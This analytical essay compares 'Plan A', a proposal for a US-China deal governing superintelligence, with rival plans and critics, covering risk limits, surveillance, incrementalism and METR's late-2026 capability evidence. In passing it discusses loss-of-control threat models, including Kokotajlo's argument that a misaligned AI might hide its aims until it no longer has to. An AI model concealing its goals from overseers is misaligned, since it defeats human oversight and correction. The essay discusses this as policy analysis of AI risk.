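Whether the government should reject the joint project depends on whether it can maintain a halt on building superintelligence. Suppose a successful halt would leave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from existing AI. If the government can maintain the halt, that option meets the standard, and the government should reject the joint project. If it can't, and rejecting the joint project leads to the open race, then rejecting it doubles the risk.

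Most real cases are somewhere in between. If q is the chance that a halt holds, and a failed halt leads to the open race, then:

risk from attempting a halt = 0.5% × q + 30% × (1 − q)

| Chance that the halt holds | Risk of catastrophe | Better than the joint project (15%)? | Within the 1% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 22.6% | No | No |
| 50% | 15.3% | No, but very close | No |
| 75% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
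| 99% | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |

Attempting the halt is better than the joint project if the halt has more than about a 51% chance of holding, but it meets the 1% limit only if that chance is above about 98%. Someone who rejects the joint project because it breaks the 1% limit should apply the same limit to the halt. Much of the argument about Plan S, the full shutdown, is about how likely the halt is to hold and what would happen if it failed.

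The right standard can also depend on who is choosing. A company with four close rivals may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. The same may be true of each rival, yet a law could stop all five. Barrett makes the general point that what a group can do depends on its ability to coordinate, not just on what each member can do alone. So even if a company has no real choice about whether to continue, the government that regulates it may have one. A fixed limit therefore suits a government's licensing decisions better than a company's decision about whether to drop out of a race.

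A simple limit on risk doesn't account for the benefits lost by not building a system. Under a 1% limit on extinction risk, a system with a 1.1% risk that would cure most cancers fails, while a useless one with a 0.9% risk passes. The usual defence of a limit is that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a strong argument, though a delay would also mean that people die of cancers the system could have cured.

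### Can anyone measure the risk?

A 1% limit on risk isn't much use if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. To be 95% confident that a failure has less than a 1% chance, an engineer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run 300 such trials with superintelligence. Experts disagree a lot about the risk, but estimates have to rely heavily on their judgement because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there is no relevant historical data on loss of control.

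Supporters of limits reply that the developer should bear the burden of this uncertainty. Suppose half of the experts say the risk is 0.1%, the other half say it is 20%, and a regulator has no reason to trust one group more. The average is about 10%, so the developer can't meet the limit until it gives the regulator good reason to dismiss the 20% estimate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which regulators approve large training runs in advance. If a developer can't assure them that the risks are low enough, it shouldn't start the run.

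This reply seems right for the most dangerous systems, but regulators could easily apply it too widely and block harmless ones. The first of Clymer and colleagues' four arguments, that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, helps avoid this. Developers can often make that case fairly easily for a weak model, without putting an exact number on the risk. The difficult cases are systems that could cause a catastrophe, and caution matters most for those.

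Another worry is that a developer can write a convincing safety case for a system that isn't safe. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases focus on showing that a finished model passes its tests. Aircraft are safe partly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development. Without similar care, an AI safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the developer has built. Ziosi and colleagues add that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create false confidence. Ryan Greenblatt, another of Plan A's authors, also doubts that safety cases are useful and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

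Clymer and colleagues suggest having outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators hear both sides. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Even so, an opposing case is probably worth its cost when the developer stands to earn billions from approval.

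### When nothing passes

A limit on risk can't help anyone choose between options that all exceed it. The open race, with a 30% chance of killing everyone, and the joint project, with a 15% chance, both fail, but the joint project would mean over a billion fewer expected deaths, so a government would be making a terrible mistake if it treated them as equally bad.

One solution is to apply the limit first and then compare the options. If some pass, the government chooses among them, taking their benefits into account. If none pass, it chooses the one with the lowest risk. Nuclear regulators rarely need this fallback because they can shut the plant.

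The limit still matters after the government has settled for a 15% risk, because exceeding it is a reason to keep looking for a safer plan. A ranking gives the government no such reason once it has found the best of the three plans. In the example above, suppose better verification raised the chance that a halt would hold from 50% to 75%. The risk of attempting the halt would then be about 8%, much lower than that of the joint project. The verification work would be worth paying for, even though 8% is still far above the limit.

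Every developer in a race has an incentive to say that no acceptable option exists and that its own plan is the least bad, so this claim could become a routine excuse. Someone who doesn't profit from the plan should check whether it's true, including whether the government has seriously tried to make stopping possible.

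## What did the authors and critics of Plan A compare it with?

The AI Futures Project also calls Plan A the "least bad plan we currently know of" in the subtitle of its announcement, though it doesn't build AI and has less to gain from the claim than a developer would. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up Kokotajlo's interview for 80,000 Hours, describe the plan as "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but report his view that every alternative is worse. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is close to his 15% estimate.

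In a postscript to the scenario, the team says that critics should compare Plan A with other options that governments really have. It objects to comparisons with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" that involves no hard choices. Demsetz asked much the same of economists. The team itself supplied four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. The AI Futures Project also lists a supplement on comparing possible plans on the scenario's website.

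Writing for the AI Futures Project the day after Plan A's release, Thomas Larsen asked for more competing proposals. He linked to proposals by OpenAI, the White House and others, but complained that nobody had publicly worked through any of them as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. He argued that this makes them harder to judge, because their tradeoffs and contradictions stay hidden.

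### Plan A as a floor

Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that, of Kokotajlo's reasons for publishing, he best remembers that the plan is "supposed to be a floor". When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to compete with China, or a job retraining programme, Alexander suggests asking whether the politician knows where this would ultimately lead, and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's. If not, he says, voters should consider demanding something better.

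This kind of floor is the best plan so far rather than a fixed minimum of safety. It rises whenever somebody publishes a better plan, and it may be far too low. One supporter, Eli Tyre, calls Plan A his best guess at what the world should do, mainly because so few serious contenders engage with the details.

The floor is a useful test for rival plans but a poor one for single policies. A government could run a retraining programme alongside Plan A, so it would be more useful to ask whether the programme is worth its cost and whether it would make any of the larger plans easier or harder to carry out.

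Plan A also has an advantage in this comparison, because its story assumes an America that makes only good choices, while the politician's data centre ban has to get past Congress, the courts and lobbyists. A fair comparison would assume the same government for both proposals, either a wise one or the real one. A wise government might use the time gained from a ban to negotiate a careful treaty, while the real one might adopt Plan A's controls but drop its protections against concentrated power, a danger that Alexander himself raises in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

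Alexander has a better argument, which he takes from the economist Milton Friedman. Political change happens in crises, and whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes it. Alexander therefore thinks opponents of Plan A should ask what they expect the government to do once an AI crisis is obvious, and whether they would like that better. This compares Plan A with whatever a frightened government would improvise, rather than with today's policy. A libertarian who dislikes Plan A might still prefer it to hurried nationalisation of AI companies.

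### Naam's free society

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, called Plan A's main restrictions "a recipe for authoritarianism". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but he thinks their proposals would produce it, as well-meant proposals often did in the twentieth century. He wants AI safety to preserve a decentralised, private and free society, in which companies and governments check one another.

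Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing Plan A with a world where AI advances as fast as the authors predict, nobody restricts it much, and nothing goes seriously wrong. Mowshowitz thinks no such world is plausible, so it can't be the comparison. He adds that Naam, as people in politics usually do, lists a proposal's downsides and then calls for a mysterious alternative that has none.

The charge about speed is unfair to Naam, who doesn't expect AI to advance that fast. He calls the threat "made up" and argues that steep diminishing returns make a runaway improvement in AI software improbable. He says he would change his mind given evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs that might plausibly want to do harm. He compares Plan A with a slower and safer world, so he doesn't have to explain how freedom would survive superintelligence in 2030. Mowshowitz partly concedes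 this when he writes that anyone who expects AI to turn out fine without major intervention should oppose Plan A. He also doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam. That guess may be right, but it has no bearing on whether returns diminish.

The complaint about a missing alternative is fairer. Naam supports one concrete measure, third-party audits, but the rest of what he asks for is a list of good qualities that Plan A also aims for. He doesn't explain what would keep power dispersed if one company's AI became far more capable than everyone else's. He may not need to if he is right about diminishing returns, but if he is wrong, auditors could only report the problem, not stop it.

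Naam could also make his objection without relying on a forecast, by arguing that no danger entitles a government to violate certain rights. He would then have to hold every option to the same standard, including a race that ends with one company or one president in control of superintelligence.

Mowshowitz answers this version by saying that income tax reporting, the war on drugs and the response to Covid restricted Americans more than Plan A would, often for worse reasons, without making America an authoritarian state. That is a good reply to the charge of authoritarianism, but having tolerated several bad laws doesn't give a country a reason to pass another. His other comparison is more useful. He asks whether people would prefer Plan A's restrictions or those that would follow if unrestricted AI caused a pandemic as bad as Covid. The answer depends on how likely such a pandemic is and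 how much Plan A would reduce that likelihood.

### The surveillance exchange

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the LessWrong critique that objected to the missing procedure for settling disputes, is more specific about privacy than Naam. Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run in monitored data centres, where optical taps would give governments physical access to people's prompts and the AI's answers. Plan A also predicts that the whole economy will depend on AI. The critic concludes that governments could easily read almost anything that matters, including business plans and the strategies of rival politicians.

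Plan A does propose "zero data retention" for consumers, which means that AI companies keep no record of their conversations. The critic finds this protection thin. The plan caps the computing power that may run under each privacy rule, measured in equivalents of the H100, a powerful AI chip that costs about $40,000:

| Privacy rule | Worldwide cap (H100 equivalents) | Share of the total if every cap is full |
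| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero data retention | 100 thousand | about 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | about 0.1% |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | about 99.9% |

Chatting uses far less computing power than running factories, so the protected share of private conversations would be larger than these percentages. But the critic says that only comparatively stupid AIs could run under the strictest rule. The critic also points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but none to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

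An author from the AI Futures Project replied that they thought surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see much less of how they trained and regulated it. The author thought only Plan S could plausibly be called less frightening, and asked the critic to sketch any other plan they preferred.

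Another commenter made a similar argument, pointing out that the US government can already, in theory, read conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. In this commenter's view, Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, removes an option that few people use and that governments will probably abolish anyway. The commenter asked the critic how likely such models were to remain available throughout an intelligence explosion. The critic thought the chance was pretty low but saw no reason to give up, arguing that people who work on AI safety don't accept a super-powerful AI for the National Security Agency just because the agency is likely to want one.

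The critic is right about this. Plan A is a recommendation, and a harmful measure doesn't become good advice just because governments would probably adopt it anyway. The commenter eventually agreed for the most part, and would not have objected if the critic had said that the ban was likely anyway, that it was bad for privacy, and that Plan A should not have supported it.

Comparing Plan A with Plans B, C and D can show which of the four is best for privacy, but deciding whether Plan A should contain the ban requires comparing it with Plan A without the ban. The author who replied to the critic partly made this comparison, conceding that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban and with much more zero-retention computing. The main drawback would be biological risk. One participant predicted that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. An author agreed that they probably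 would eventually, but thought that the defences built in the story's early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also relies on the claim that governments can already read everything. It says that the taps would only let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see today. One reader objected that a government taking such access now uses up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. Another noted that officials normally need a good reason to suspect wrongdoing before they can compel a company to hand over recorded chats. A baseline should contain what a government would probably do, and these obstacles mean it would probably read less than the claim suggests.

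Alexander's essay on chip regulation compares Plan A's chip controls with the rules for other American industries. He likens the controls to those on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and nobody thinks the rules have created a dystopia. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He also lists chip rules that the Trump administration quietly adopted in January 2026, such as a requirement that chipmakers check their customers' identities, as banks do. He had heard no complaints about these rules from people who called Plan A the end of freedom.

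This is a good answer to people who call registering chips Orwellian. It doesn't answer the LessWrong critic, because a pharmacy's database records who bought a pill, while a tap in a data centre could carry everything a person tells an AI. Alexander also says that Plan A's zero retention is the only way people will ever stop AI companies from reviewing alarming chats, as OpenAI does now. Because of the caps, zero retention would stop these reviews for only part of AI use.

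### Soares and the full shutdown

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared Plan A with Plan S, another plan on the authors' list, as the postscript asks critics to do. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He thinks that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In his view, the honest conclusion would be to stop building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and people would be unlikely to listen.

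Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the research might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of solving alignment. If it fails, there is a 20% chance that leaders see the warning and switch, and a shutdown then works half the time. The chance of a good outcome is:

10% + (90% × 20% × 50%) = 19%

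Nearly half of that comes from the switch. A government that could go straight to Plan S would have a 50% chance, so someone with these beliefs should prefer Plan S but would still choose Plan A over a race. With the other figures unchanged, Plan A becomes the better choice once its chance of solving alignment exceeds about 44%. Soares and the authors can therefore agree on what to compare and still disagree, because their estimates of how hard alignment is are very different.

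Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but this addresses Soares's worry only if people know they have failed to solve it. He expects them to believe a wrong answer, in which case they would end the pause on schedule.

The authors object to Plan S mainly because they think a shutdown wouldn't last, and how long any deal would hold is a large question in itself. One commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wanted to use the growing political momentum for Plan S. Another replied that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia, and that once it lapsed the world would have to choose between Plans A, B, C and D again. But a 30-year shutdown would still be worthwhile if people used the time to find a safer way to build AI, because the later choice would be easier.

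Alexander argues, in a point he says didn't make it into the scenario's main text, that delaying AI leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with. At some point the remaining danger from AI falls below the danger from everything else, and further delay does harm. He thinks this point is decades away, not centuries. His argument counts against a permanent shutdown, but it could still allow one of 20 years.

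### Tabarrok and the market

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok compared Plan A with continuing AI development on its current course. He asked what anyone could have learned about making Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023. (Anthropic has kept Mythos, one of its models, from the general public because of its hacking ability.) He thinks alignment has improved alongside capabilities and should keep improving because customers want AI that does what they ask. He would not make big sacrifices of property rights or give new institutions a lot of power without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions".

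Larsen replied that Tabarrok had the plan wrong, since it recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation is "Buy Time". Each has a point. Kokotajlo does put buying time first among the plan's four principles, and Larsen's summary leaves out the six-month halt in 2029. But Tabarrok's example is a pause at 2023 capabilities, which the Plan A team wouldn't defend. When Krier made the same argument about the much weaker GPT-2, they replied that pausing at low capability slows safety research, so they would keep scaling until AI is about as capable as people can control.

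Tabarrok doesn't need to propose a new plan, because his alternative already exists, but he should forecast where it leads. His argument about customers is plausible for faults they can see. If a chatbot ignores instructions, people will switch to another one. Kokotajlo replies that a misaligned AI smart enough to understand its situation might hide its aims until it no longer has to. Customers would then have no way to reward the safer company.

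Kokotajlo also argues that safety takes time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. In a close race, a company that takes an extra six months to work on alignment may lose its customers to one that doesn't. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. He supports this mostly by analogy with other hard problems, few of which anyone has solved in three months. The analogy is a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show how long they would be.

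In June, before Plan A came out, Tabarrok wrote that if nobody is willing to pay for something, it is "probably not that important", though he acknowledged exceptions. Mowshowitz replies that the exceptions are the useful part, because anyone who can explain why a market fails to supply something has found an opportunity to do good. The risk of extinction is a clear case, because most of the people who would bear it are not an AI company's customers.

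Tabarrok also applies his standard of proof unevenly, since he wants an extremely clear vision before governments intervene but not before companies continue developing AI. Demanding more evidence for a more intrusive policy is reasonable when the policy is certain to reduce property rights and may not bring the intended benefit. But how much evidence to demand should also depend on how bad it would be to act too late. Alexander points out that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A now, and that governments in the story consider it only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is hard to miss. Until then he wants "low-risk, reversible steps", which Tabarrok might accept.

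### Must a critic have a better plan?

Several of Plan A's defenders answered critics by asking for an alternative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the plan "by no means perfect" and said he would love to see critics set out a stronger vision, though he thought that would be hard. Alexander said that people who reject Plan A's way of dispersing power owe everyone an explanation of their "magical zero-cost, zero-regulatory-burden alternative". Mowshowitz replied "Not with that attitude" to those who say that America or China would never agree, and told them to work on something else.

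It is reasonable to ask critics of Plan A to compare it with an alternative, because a government that rejects every plan still gets the default. A critic who says "don't do this" is therefore recommending whatever would happen instead, and should be willing to defend it. The comparison also shows when critics hold Plan A to a standard that their own preference would fail.

A critic can identify a real flaw in a plan without offering a better one. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the American government as a single actor. In the story, an alarmed president picks a strategy and quickly binds the country to it for a decade. In reality, Congress controls spending, courts hear claims about property, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman can be right about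 this without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

The demand is also very hard to meet. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A. If only people who had done as much work could object, hardly anyone could, and experts on Chinese politics or constitutional law would have to keep quiet about the parts they understand best. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, largely endorses the plan but considers its growth forecasts high. It guesses 30% to 60% a year, compared with the plan's figure of a little over 80%. This objection is useful, and making it requires only a different forecast.

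Plan A's authors don't always insist on a rival plan themselves. When Krier mocked their proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion, they replied that they didn't love it either and wanted someone to work out a better version. They added that AI persuasion would be a worse problem in the world Krier prefers. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer his objection, because the seriousness of the problem doesn't make the tax workable.

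What critics need to show depends on what they claim. Someone who says that part of Plan A would fail should explain how. Someone who says that governments should reject it needs either a better option or a fixed minimum standard that it fails to meet. A critic can also say that the plan looks bad and that they don't know what to do, which is a reason to spend more on finding other plans.

Defenders should also keep the plan fixed long enough for people to compare it with something. The author who answered the surveillance objection said that Plan A could do without its ban on open weights. Larsen told another commenter that total research transparency, one of Kokotajlo's four principles, is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan and that laxer versions would do. Such flexibility is good in a policy, and each concession may be sensible. But a critic who shows that one version is worse than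 Plan C can then be told that another isn't, and the authors' estimates of success may not apply to the version they end up defending.

### Krier and muddling through

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that he needs a plan. He dislikes any big plan made in advance for something as broad as AI and the economy. He says government strategies usually keep options open, whereas a step-by-step guide closes them. He thinks societies should rely on the trial and error they have always used, except for a narrow set of risks, such as biological ones, that call for precaution.

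The political economist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of this view in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He described two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials list all their values, consider every possible policy, and use theory to predict which would serve those values best. In the "branch" method, they start from the present policy, compare a few options that differ slightly from it, choose one, and repeat the process when they see the results. An official using the root method to control inflation would have to rank stable prices against full employment, business profits, small savings and much else. An official using the branch method would compare two or three familiar measures and pick the one with the best mix of results.

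Lindblom argued that officials mostly use the branch method and are right to, because nobody has the knowledge or time for the root method. He added that people find it hard to rank their values in the abstract, and discover what they want by choosing between actual policies. They can also agree on a policy for different reasons. In his example, liberals and conservatives in Congress both supported wider old-age insurance, liberals to strengthen federal welfare programmes and conservatives to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

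Small steps also protect against error. Officials know roughly what a small change will do because they have made similar ones before. Each step tests the prediction behind it, and officials can usually correct a mistake fairly quickly. No single official has to think of everything, because most important interests have some group or agency that will protest if they are overlooked.

Lindblom poses a serious challenge to Alexander's minimum standard. Alexander wants to know where a politician thinks everything will end up, but Lindblom would say that nobody can know and that good policy doesn't depend on knowing. A supporter of muddling through still has to choose, but only the next step. Krier could do that by saying which safety audits he would require this year.

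Lindblom admitted that officials who compare only small changes can overlook an excellent policy because no earlier step led towards it, and that some values have nobody to speak for them. Yehezkel Dror (1964), in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, argued that the method works only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. AI policy in 2026 meets these conditions poorly, since the problems change with every generation of models.

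Muddling through also fails if people can't see their mistakes, can't respond in time, or don't survive them. The hidden misalignment Kokotajlo describes would deprive people of the feedback this method depends on. Speed matters just as much. Suppose a government needs a year to notice a problem and change a rule. Over ten years it can make about ten corrections, but in an intelligence explosion that lasts nine months it can't complete one. Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a discontinuous leap. Plan A doesn't predict one either and expects smooth progress over months or years. But smooth progress can still be too fast for a legislature, so Krier's argument also requires it to be slow.

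Krier's exception for biological risks supports the same point. He doesn't say exactly why they deserve precaution, but presumably it's because a society can't learn to handle pandemics by trial and error. The same reasoning would apply to permanent loss of control over AI, if that is a real possibility. Krier considers it much less likely than Plan A does, partly because he doubts that a superintelligence has to be a single entity with drives of its own. So his case for muddling through also depends on a forecast of how likely loss of control is.

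Plan A says that it allows ten years of "muddling and figuring safety out on the fly", while the other plans allow a few months at most for trying out alignment techniques. In the interview, Kokotajlo compared the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials from two hostile governments talked constantly about who would do what next. In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described this sort of mixture, in which a few fundamental decisions, such as entering a war, set the conditions for many small ones.

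A commenter on the authors' reply to Krier pointed out that the deal's compulsory transparency might leave more room for experiments later but would still be a very big change at the start. Part of that change would be permanent, since nobody can unpublish research. Lindblom would advise starting with the small measures on Plan A's near-term list, such as tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers, and learning from them while there is time.

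The authors go too far when they conclude that Krier in practice supports something like Plan D, the open race. He says that well-designed regulation can be desirable, and that a lot could be demanded of AI companies on transparency. He also approves of work already under way, such as outside audits and monitoring of models' reasoning. But he doesn't explain what would keep companies from racing ahead of these measures. If nothing would, his approach leads roughly to Plan D.

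### Which objections need a comparator?

Some of these objections apply to Plan A whatever the alternatives are, while others make sense only if someone specifies what would happen instead.

| Objection | Does it need a comparator? |
| --- | --- |
| A country that depends less on AI chips could gain by destroying both sides' chips | No, because it follows from the plan's own design |
| A president can't impose the plan alone | No, because American law settles it |
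| The growth forecasts are too high | No, because evidence about growth settles it |
| Governments must never have access to everyone's conversations | No, but the same minimum applies to every other plan |
| Plan A would increase surveillance | Yes, the surveillance that would probably happen anyway |
| Plan A shouldn't ban open weights | Yes, Plan A without the ban |
| A full shutdown would be safer | Yes, Plan S, including the chance that it breaks down |
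| The market will produce aligned AI | Yes, Plan A's results set against those of continued competition |
| A big plan leaves too little room for trial and error | Yes, the time that other approaches leave for it |

The LessWrong critic's objection, in the first row, is that China might decide it would suffer less than the United States if both lost their chips. To answer this, Plan A would have to change the mechanism or show that neither country could expect to gain. Pointing out that Plan D is dangerous doesn't address the objection.

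A real flaw in a plan may not be a reason to choose a different one, because the alternatives may share it. Friedman's point about Congress and the courts also counts against Plans B and C, since they too require the government to control AI companies. It counts much less against Plan D, which requires no new law. His objection therefore weakens the case for preferring Plan A to an open race, but does little to help choose between Plan A and sabotaging China.

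## Which default future should be the baseline?

Two people can both compare Plan A with what would happen otherwise, as official appraisal calls for, and still reach opposite verdicts because they forecast different futures. Naam expects diminishing returns to keep AI from running away, so he thinks the plan's restrictions have drawbacks and almost no benefit. Plan A predicted superintelligence in 2030 by default, so it treated the same drawbacks as worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

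In comments that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says the two sides of this split hold "totally incompatible worldviews" about how fast AI is advancing and how much it matters. The scenario's authors think superintelligence of some kind will arrive by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. Detractors call the plan naive about human coordination and a threat to freedom. Yet they don't seem to think it naive to assume that a transition to superintelligence would go well by default, and they don't seem to worry that superintelligence could itself concentrate power. Buterin thinks their position makes total sense if AI is a normal technology and none if superintelligence is possible by 2030.

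Buterin has no idea whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is coming in 2030. He would join the detractors if he were confident of the first. Confidence in the second would bring him closer to the paper's position, though he would still call its plan naive and every other option "naive squared".

His remark is a good answer to the common complaint that Plan A is naive. Plan A needs two hostile governments to keep a deal for a decade. An open race needs companies to solve alignment in a hurry, and a full shutdown needs every future government to resist restarting. If superintelligence is coming soon, anyone who rejects Plan A as naive has to show that another option depends less on luck.

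Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A would be a mistake if AI progress is slow, and he doesn't think it's obvious that the plan's downsides are small enough to ignore how likely slow progress is. So even a sympathetic reader's case for Plan A depends heavily on a forecast of AI progress.

### Measures that help in one future and harm in the other

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the slower view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

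They argue that a measure suited to one kind of AI can make the other kind more dangerous. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is normal, the main dangers come from people who use it for terrorism, cyberwarfare, undermining democracy or, most commonly, business practices that widen inequality, and concentrating control of the models could make some of those dangers worse. Open models give more people the ability to defend against misuse, but they could also help someone build a superintelligence that nobody controls.

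Policymakers faced with a conflict like this tend to compromise, but Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work here. They are probably right about partial restrictions on who may have powerful models. A licensing scheme that covered only the ten largest developers would entrench those ten, while an eleventh could still build the dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for transparency, which they think reduces risk either way.

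If they are right, a strict plan can do harm in a slow future beyond delaying useful inventions, because somebody could misuse the inspectors and legal powers that enforce the slowdown. How much harm depends on the design, and Buterin points out that some kinds of pause button concentrate power far more than others. He counts two to five actors who, under Plan A's threat of mutual destruction, could each shut down advanced computing for everyone, including themselves. He prefers this to letting one to five actors cut off whoever they dislike while exempting themselves.

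Some restrictions could be worthwhile even if progress is slow. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that a pause could give countries time to agree on how to avoid releasing models that lead to mass cyberattacks, which don't require superintelligence.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's position was harder to classify as "slow". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call advanced AI transformative, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his coauthors would start by asking how to make that testing faster.

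The missing quadrant in the title of Kapoor and colleagues' paper refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. Another group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and expects technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They see alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central.

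This is a useful correction to forecasts that assume change will happen at the same speed everywhere, though bottlenecks slow change much more in some places than in others. A drug company needs regulators' approval before it sells a new medicine, while an AI company generally needs no outside approval to have its models run experiments on their successors. If the danger is losing control of an AI inside the company, slow change in hospitals and courts does nothing to delay it. Kapoor and colleagues do take the automation of AI research seriously, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the agents wrote.

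### What the evidence of late 2026 settles

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Another year at that rate would multiply the horizon by about ten, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

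The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

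It is much less clear where the trend leads. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings were therefore relatively easy. The Plan A team doesn't know what horizon would be enough to automate coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding.

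METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR tried to correct for this by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

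The evidence that moved forecasters most came from inside Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

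The team behind Plan A changed its forecast within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. By their definition, this is AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

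This new baseline makes action more urgent but makes Plan A, as written, look worse. The president in the story makes the offer to China in 2029, which could be two years after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If the November forecast is right, a government that adopted the July plan would probably start too late. Lifland and colleagues now say that an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, would be ideal.

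Eleven days later, Naam (2026) published nearly the opposite reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and measures time horizons at an 80% success rate rather than METR's usual 50%. The same models' benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI found and 41 times longer than Google found. The ratios he gives imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

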